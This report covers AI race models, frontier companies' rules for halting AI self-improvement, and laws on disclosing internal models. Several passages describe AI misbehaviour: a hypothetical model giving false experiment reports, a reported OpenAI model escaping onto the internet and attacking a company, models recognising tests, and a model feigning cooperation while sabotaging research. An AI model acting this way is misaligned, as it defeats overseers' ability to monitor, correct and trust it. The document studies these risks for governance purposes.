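| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could reduce enmity, for example by merging projects, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

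### Why more information can raise the danger

The paper compares this case with two others. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Two teams in this position choose the same level of safety, and each expects to win half the time. A small cut in safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning but adds risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/2e, again capped at 1.

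In the other case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability c then chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), capped at 1. A strong team chooses more safety because it will probably win, while a weak team will seldom win and so loses little by making its rare wins dangerous.

Putting numbers into the paper's formulas for two teams gives these average chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Only their own | Everyone's |
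|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. The paper's abstract contains a broader claim, that the danger increases the more teams know about each other. According to the body of the paper, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the last two rows.

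When skill matters a lot, the race is more dangerous if teams' capabilities are public. If each of two teams knows only its own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it was weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner is dangerous whenever the two are close, which happens more often than both being weak.

These are averages, and a particular disclosure can have a much larger effect in either direction. Suppose enmity is 0.5, Company A has a capability of 1.2 and Company B has 1.0. If each knows only its own capability, Company A wins with a safety of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If both publish their capabilities, they learn that the lead is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. But if Company B's capability were 0.6, publication would reveal a lead of 0.6, so Company A could take full precautions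 and the chance would fall to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share information when enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep it private otherwise. They doubted that anyone could have much control over this, and noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### What changes when luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research depends partly on luck, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* through a number they call decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 0, the race is a coin toss. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 73% at 5 and 98% at 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one, including its safety level for the leader.

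Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information about capability is safer than private information, except in highly decisive races, where luck plays little part. Two evenly matched teams that know they are close have a strong reason to cut corners if the smallest advantage wins. If luck plays a large part in the result, a small cut in safety gains them little, and both teams soon become more careful. Teams that know only their own capability respond more slowly. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public information becomes less safe than private information once decisiveness exceeds about 6. Teams that don't know even their own capability remain at least as safe as teams with private information.

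They expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. That would favour openness about capabilities in a young field and caution later. Nobody has measured how decisive the race to automate AI research is, so the model can't be used to determine whether openness or caution is better for the companies now.

The historical cases in the paper fit the theory loosely. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, though, and Sputnik is better evidence that news of a rival's success speeds up work than that it makes people careless.

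### Testing the other assumptions

The 2013 model assumes that only the winning team can cause a disaster. But two AI companies could both build dangerous systems, and either one could cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, they find that both sides take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This increases the danger. However, a company that comes second can still sell its model, which makes losing less painful. That lowers enmity and so reduces the danger.

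A larger lead may not always help either. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses an earlier version of the model and links a larger lead to lower risk when enmity is low but to higher risk when enmity is high.

In the race model, safety precautions always slow a company down, so the results apply only to precautions that a company could skip to get ahead. Months of extra testing do delay a company, but other precautions help it go faster. Company A, for example, would move faster if it had a reliable way to catch its AI's false reports.

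The example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 has no regulator, but one is easy to add. If the regulator forbids both companies to go below a safety of 0.5, Company B can no longer win by cutting its safety to 0.2, so Company A can raise its own to 0.7 and stay ahead. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 30%. With a minimum of 0.8, Company A can take full precautions. In both cases, the leader ends up safer than the rule requires.

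The model assumes that teams may lack information about a rival but never hold false beliefs about it. Real rivals can. In the late 1950s, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information might have prevented the build-up. In the two-company example, if the true lead is 0.6 but both companies believe it is 0.2, Company A needlessly cuts its safety from 1 to 0.4.

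People may also behave differently from the teams in the equations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose in each round between a safe step and an unsafe step that was one and a half times as long. Unsafe steps also paid more immediately, but raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between maximums of 60% and 90%. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose an unsafe step after their opponent had done so. There was weaker evidence that they tended to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead. Every pair could see the state of the race, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have led to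 safer choices. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could affect everyone.

### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can respond to a rival's actions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may keep going until disaster occurs.

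Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help. If each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, and trust is at an intermediate level, faster detection can tempt each firm to keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither does.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which firms can change speed at any time but see each other's models only after deployment. It finds that this delay makes it harder for firms to cooperate in holding back. If the safe pace is half the maximum speed and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. When the risk of disaster is moderate, a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each firm could shorten the delay.

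This conflicts with the 2013 result less than it seems to. A company that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, but if it learns that the rival has slowed down, it has a reason to slow down too, provided it can respond in time.

### Rivals, regulators and proof of safety

A company's safety warning may also reveal its progress to rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and began helping defenders to fix them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) points out that competitors also learned from the announcement that someone had built such a model. Public records don't show whether this sped up any of their work. But in another case, OpenAI has reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of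 hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Ding models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning contains no technical details, but its rival knows that advanced laboratories find such dangers more often. The rival may therefore conclude that it is falling behind, and speed up. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such proof publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others, and a warning makes the rival speed up 61% of the time. Larger rewards for publishing lead to more warnings, but they also make the rival speed up more often. If the rewards are high enough, warnings increase the risk of an accident.

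Ding then lets laboratories report confidentially to defenders instead. Public warnings now make the rival speed up only 8% of the time, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes the rival never sees the confidential reports.

A company could report a capability to a regulator without telling its rivals. The rivals' beliefs would not change, so they would have no new reason to cut corners. The report would improve safety only if the regulator acted on it, for example by enforcing a minimum level of precautions. To do that, the regulator would need to see what each company is doing, but it would not need to tell any company about another's progress. Its actions may still reveal something about that progress. If it suddenly ordered Company A to pause, Company B could guess why. A standing rule for every company would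 reveal less.

Proving that one takes precautions has a different effect. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose Company A alone proves that it will take full precautions. Company B can then win with a safety of just under 0.8. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%, but Company A loses the race.

If both companies commit to full precautions, Company A wins and there is no disaster. Both gain, because the result is worth 1 to Company A instead of 0.4, and 0.5 to Company B instead of 0.2. But Company B would gain even more by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and winning. A promise or a single inspection would not prevent this, so someone would have to keep checking both companies throughout the race.

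Evidence that a company meets a safety standard can also reveal its model's capabilities, because a safety case often includes tests of what the model can do. If an inspector saw the full evidence but told rivals only whether the company met the standard, rivals would learn much less.

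## Company rules for halting self-improvement until safety is shown

Inspectors need a written standard to check a company against, and the companies that build frontier models have mostly written their own. These documents, called safety frameworks, set out what a company will do when its models reach dangerous capabilities. METR proposed the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, and eight of those frameworks included conditions for halting development of a model.

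### How a stopping rule works

A company first chooses a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it will need new safeguards or have to stop. For example, the threshold might be a model's ability to do most of the work of developing its successor. The company tests each new model against the threshold, and again when it gives the model better tools. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place or produce a safety case. Someone in authority decides whether these are good enough, and if they aren't, the company halts until they are.

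The tests must find the most a model can do, which is difficult. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, though it thought this posed little risk. A company can allow for such errors by setting the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. The effect of a halt also depends on whether it covers internal use or only release.

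Some rules list the required safeguards in advance, and others require an argument that the system is safe. A list is easy to check, but the company may write it long before anyone knows which safeguards will work. An argument can draw on what the company has learned since, but someone has to judge it. Anthropic has moved from lists to arguments because it found lists too rigid. It acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument.

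### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in pace, or Anthropic expects it to, probably because of automation.

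Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the methods each normally triple in a year, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the pace, because twice the input may produce less than twice the progress.

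Anthropic revised the threshold in July. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI tools brought it back to normal, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI had doubled the pace. It reasons that such a trend would probably continue at the same rate instead of speeding up. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of a runaway process, but AI systems could take over a large share of the research before Anthropic had to count the threshold as crossed.

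Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research when it crosses the threshold, and to test its models' alignment systematically. It also plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for problems, to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and to publish Risk Reports that outsiders review. Separately, it recommends that every frontier developer at this level make a strong argument that its models lack dangerous goals and that nobody, including its chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers do not.

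The company promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it will wait until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

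Both promises depend on knowing what rivals are doing. Anthropic cannot easily get clear evidence about models that other companies use only internally, and it cannot assess a rival's safety argument if the rival has removed the most important evidence. Secrecy about progress and safety therefore makes these promises less likely to apply.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. They must then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway.

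Anthropic's earlier, stricter *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company dropped the unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. In return, it added the Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months, and later gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

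*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. A promise that a company would break under pressure gives little protection, but if the promise is public, people can at least see when the company breaks it.

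### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company last rewrote in full in April 2025, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. OpenAI must then tighten security. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

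OpenAI's stopping rule is the most explicit of the three, but its threshold is very high. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

The 2025 rewrite also loosened the rules on release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach.

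Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the lower level when Google has used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the higher level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. Both levels call for stronger protection of the model's weights. This version also extends safety case reviews from public releases to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. Google's internal governance bodies decide whether a safety case is adequate. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

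| Company and threshold | When a model crosses it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It could replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles in pace | Improve security, monitoring and alignment tests; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gets the equivalent of a strong engineer as an assistant | Tighten security |
| OpenAI, Critical | It is a superhuman researcher, or progress is five times as fast | Halt until it has specified adequate safeguards |
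| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress speeds up substantially | Protect the weights and review a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | It can do the work of any team improving AI | Protect the weights more strongly and review a safety case |

Company A now makes a year's worth of improvements in six months. If the trend seemed likely to accelerate further, the company would have crossed Anthropic's threshold and probably reached Google DeepMind's lower level. Under OpenAI's rules, the same company with the same safety problem could let the model work on the successor as long as its security was good enough, because it would be well short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

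### What happened when companies crossed their thresholds

On 10 November 2026, in a filing made before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen current models do. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that it did not meet the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's whole research effort.

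Counting expected acceleration is sensible, because benchmark results show a speedup only after the research behind it is finished. But it makes the decision depend on forecasts, and METR reports that it could not share some of them because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it had already completed one of its planned measures in October, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. This system is useful for preventing misuse by customers, but it does little to show that a model can safely build its successor.

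OpenAI has crossed a Critical threshold too, though in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company concluded that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It responded with stronger safeguards for the model's release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. A company that waits until it has such a model to decide how to respond will know more about the danger, but it will also have a valuable product waiting for approval.

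People can disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold even when they know what its model did. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company, Fortune (2026) asked experts whether the incident met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought if it didn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert suggested the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

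### Measuring how close a company is

Anthropic's June 2026 report on self-improvement included figures on the share of the company's code that Claude writes, how much Claude can speed up training code, and 129 research decisions. These figures describe the work that goes into AI research but don't directly measure how fast models are improving.

The share of code is the easiest to misread. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to test. Even if coding became instant, they could at most double their output. Kwa, a METR researcher, uses similar reasoning to estimate the speed of Anthropic's research from its coding figures, and notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. If code output rises by more than the other work allows, either the other work has also sped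 up or much of the extra code is less valuable.

Speeding up training code is a better test of engineering skill, because the result is easy to score. But a model can be excellent at making a given program faster and still be poor at choosing what to study. The 129 research decisions come closer to testing that judgement, but the sample is small, so chance alone could move a result near 50% by about 9 percentage points in either direction. Marking a research decision right or wrong is also harder than timing a program.

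Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at model capabilities instead, and as of August 2026 it had found no recent speedup. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, since researchers could be working faster while improvements became harder to find. A speedup in research also takes time to appear in finished models.

Another explanation is that the fastest progress was in models the public could not use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend when Anthropic's internal models are included.

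METR was able to include them in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

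METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true speedup near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic's threshold is a factor of 2, which is inside nearly all of these ranges, so the best available measurement can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. A lower threshold would be easier to enforce. If Anthropic had to act at a factor of 1.5, for example, METR's main estimate would have been strong evidence that it should. Anthropic suggests that earlier or easier thresholds, with milder requirements, might be sensible.

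Tests of individual models are also becoming less useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security-minded reading of Anthropic's report, notes that models had scored too close to the maximum on the company's best task-based tests for the tests to separate them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. In February, Anthropic had already admitted that ruling out its previous threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like.

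### Whether anyone can show in advance that a system is safe

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "Company A can use this model for research without causing a catastrophe", and divides it into smaller, testable claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does this for the risk that its models might work against the company. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment.

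The simplest safety case is that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm. This argument is hard to use for automated AI research, because a model that can do most of the research is probably also capable of sabotaging it. The company then has to argue that it would catch a harmful model in time, or that the model has no tendency to do harm.

A company must be able to monitor its models to catch harmful behaviour. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. This makes it harder for companies to argue that they would catch a harmful model, an argument they increasingly rely on.

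Evidence about a model's tendencies has limits too. Suppose Company A gives its model 3,000 experiments to report on and finds no false reports. The company can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But if the model runs 100,000 experiments a month, it could still produce up to 100 false reports a month. The estimate also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary work. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

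Combining safeguards helps only if they fail for different reasons. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If both are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, together they may still miss 10%. A company that uses its AI systems to check one another needs evidence about how often they make the same mistakes.

A safety case also depends on the safeguards working as the company describes. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before anyone at the company noticed, and it revised an earlier risk assessment as a result. A safety case written during those months could have been wrong even if it was well argued.

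The evidence may be unreliable if AI systems run the tests and write the analysis. Anthropic recommends that developers whose AI systems do much of the research seriously consider whether those systems have manipulated the key evidence. Its August report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Such a review may find mistakes that people missed, but it can't count as independent evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

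A good safety case can show that a particular model is acceptably safe for a particular use, as long as the listed safeguards stay in place. It also shows critics which assumptions to attack. It cannot rule out failures nobody has thought of, and it doesn't automatically cover the next model. A company would need either a new safety case for each successor or an argument that its whole method of building successors is safe, and nobody has yet produced a convincing argument for the safety of a whole method.

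Rapid self-improvement makes this problem worse. OpenAI's Critical threshold gives four weeks as an example of how quickly a new generation of models might arrive. At that pace, three to six generations could appear between one of Anthropic's regular Risk Reports and the next. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the next generation might already exist by then. A rule that requires proof of safety beforehand would have to slow the research to the pace of the reviews.

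### Whether AI systems would refuse to improve themselves

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that AI systems may have their own reason not to start improving themselves. People fear that a more capable AI system might not share their goals. An AI system with goals would have the same problem with its successor, which might have different goals and be able to get rid of the system that built it. The system would therefore have a reason not to build a successor until it knew how to align one.

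This weakens the common assumption that any sufficiently capable system would try to improve itself, whatever its goals. But it applies only to a system that has lasting goals, understands the danger and cannot solve the alignment problem. If the system found a way to pass on its goals, it would no longer have this reason to hold back, and its successor might pursue goals that people had never approved. A system that feared competition from other AI systems might take the risk anyway.

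The argument matters less if a company is in charge of the process. Company A decides whether to train a successor, divides the work into thousands of small tasks and rewards the model for completing them. A model that objected could refuse openly, but the company might then train it to stop refusing. The model could also pretend to cooperate and do the work badly, which would look much like the false reports Company A has already seen. Neither response is a good substitute for a rule that people can enforce.

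### Controlling internal use

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, proposed in 2025 that companies apply their safety frameworks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. Company A, for example, would have to test its model and put safeguards in place before assigning it any research.

They also recommend tiered access, so that different people and AI systems could use a model for different purposes and with different permissions. A researcher might be allowed to ask Company A's model to write code, for example, while only a few people could let it change the tools that monitor it. This would limit the damage if the model turned out to be untrustworthy.

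A separate team would apply the rules and monitor how the model was used, and an oversight board would review the important decisions. This separation matters because the researchers who want to use the model would gain the most from quick approval. At Company A, the managers planning the successor could no longer decide on their own that retraining had stopped the false reports.

Companies have adopted some of this. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes isolating models during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to computing costs. That added cost strongly tempts companies in a close race to monitor less.

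Members of an internal board would still work with, and perhaps for, the people whose plans they reviewed, and they might learn about the model mainly from those people. Tiered access would become harder to maintain if AI agents did most of the work, because an agent that needed broad permissions to do its job would have them all the time. The proposals would be better at catching carelessness than at stopping leaders determined to go ahead.

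### The company as its own judge

All three frameworks leave the final decision to the company. Its leaders choose the threshold, interpret the tests and decide whether the evidence is good enough, even though a halt could lose the company billions of dollars and its lead. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside groups tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. The paper argues that independent bodies should decide whether a company has crossed a threshold.

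Anthropic's Risk Reports provide some evidence of this problem. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey that gave little evidence about the overall risk.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration due to AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic thought it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. One set of figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

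The public wording accurately described 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. But "less than 2" gives a reader a different impression from "very nearly 2, and possibly more", and only someone who had read the private report could have noticed the difference.

A company can also change the rule. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a leading company's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it is technically below the threshold. If he is right, the published rule would matter much less than the judgement of the people applying it. Anthropic has rewritten its definition of the threshold twice since February 2026, though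 in November it declared that it had met the new one.

The companies reasonably reply that their own staff know the models best, and that nobody can write precise tests years ahead for abilities that don't yet exist. They also publish much more about their reasoning than companies in most other industries do. Anthropic shares its unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. It must also get an outside review if a model has crossed the threshold and the public report omits important evidence. It agrees that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, for all frontier developers.

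That reply is a good argument for having companies do the first assessment but a weaker one for letting them make the final decision, because detailed knowledge of a model doesn't remove the pressure to approve it. Dario Amodei comes close to conceding this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they still choose their own thresholds.

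## What companies must disclose about unreleased systems

California's law also requires the largest developers to tell the state about risks from models that only their own staff use. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has some similar requirements in its AI Act and a code of practice. These rules mainly address how companies manage risk. Toner and colleagues note that the California and EU rules do little to show how far a company has automated its AI research.

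### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, was over $500 million in the previous year.

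A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

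Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The company must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to someone outside the company.

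The public would have seen more under an earlier version of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. Legislators took internal-use assessments out of the public disclosure rules, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and cut the maximum fine per violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

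New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found its rules on internal use nearly identical to California's. The act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and it requires large developers to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. It covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

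The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A company can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it complies. For the most capable models, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a high-level description of how it manages risk. It does not have to submit a detailed report on a model, with test results, until it places the model on the market. But it must report serious incidents, such as major cybersecurity breaches, at any stage of a model's life.

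The EU rules are less clear about models that never go on sale. Kwon and Casper think the rules usually cover them, because the AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they argue that speeding up the development of commercial models doesn't qualify. Toner and colleagues point out that the Act may not reach internal use outside the EU, which is a larger problem because the leading American companies do most of their research in the United States.

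| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect January 2027 | In force and enforceable |
| Routine information on internal use | Summaries of risk assessments, usually every three months | The same | High-level description of risk management |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
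| What the public sees | Safety framework; a report on each released model | The same | Summaries, where these help to manage the risk |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Varies with the harm |

### Gaps in the coverage of internal use

Kwon and Casper identified three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that go out of date, and regulators' inability to check what companies tell them.

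The state laws require a company to review its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. Neither state defines "extensively", so the scope of the laws is unclear. The word could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on the results.

Company A, for example, gave its model to researchers in February, set it to work on a successor in April and released it in September. Suppose it reports to California at the end of each quarter. If it treats the February use as extensive, the state receives a summary at the end of March, before work on the successor begins. If it decides the use became extensive only in April, the state may receive nothing until the end of June, when the successor has been in development for almost three months. The public gets its report in September either way.

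California's revenue test would also exclude a well-funded independent laboratory that sold nothing from the definition of a large developer. The laboratory would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to send the state summaries of internal risk, however capable its model was. Companies that keep all their work private are the most likely to be exempt from the summaries.

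Assessments of internal models go out of date because a company can change these models every day, whereas customers expect a released model to stay much the same. Both states' laws let the company decide which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure. If a company made one change a day, and each made the model 1% better at research, the model would be about 2.4 times as good after 90 days, although no single change looked important. The EU code requires a new assessment when a model's abilities or tools change materially, but the company again decides which changes are material.

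Even a quarterly report can miss the whole period of a model's internal use before its announcement. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Six weeks is less than half the time between two quarterly reports.

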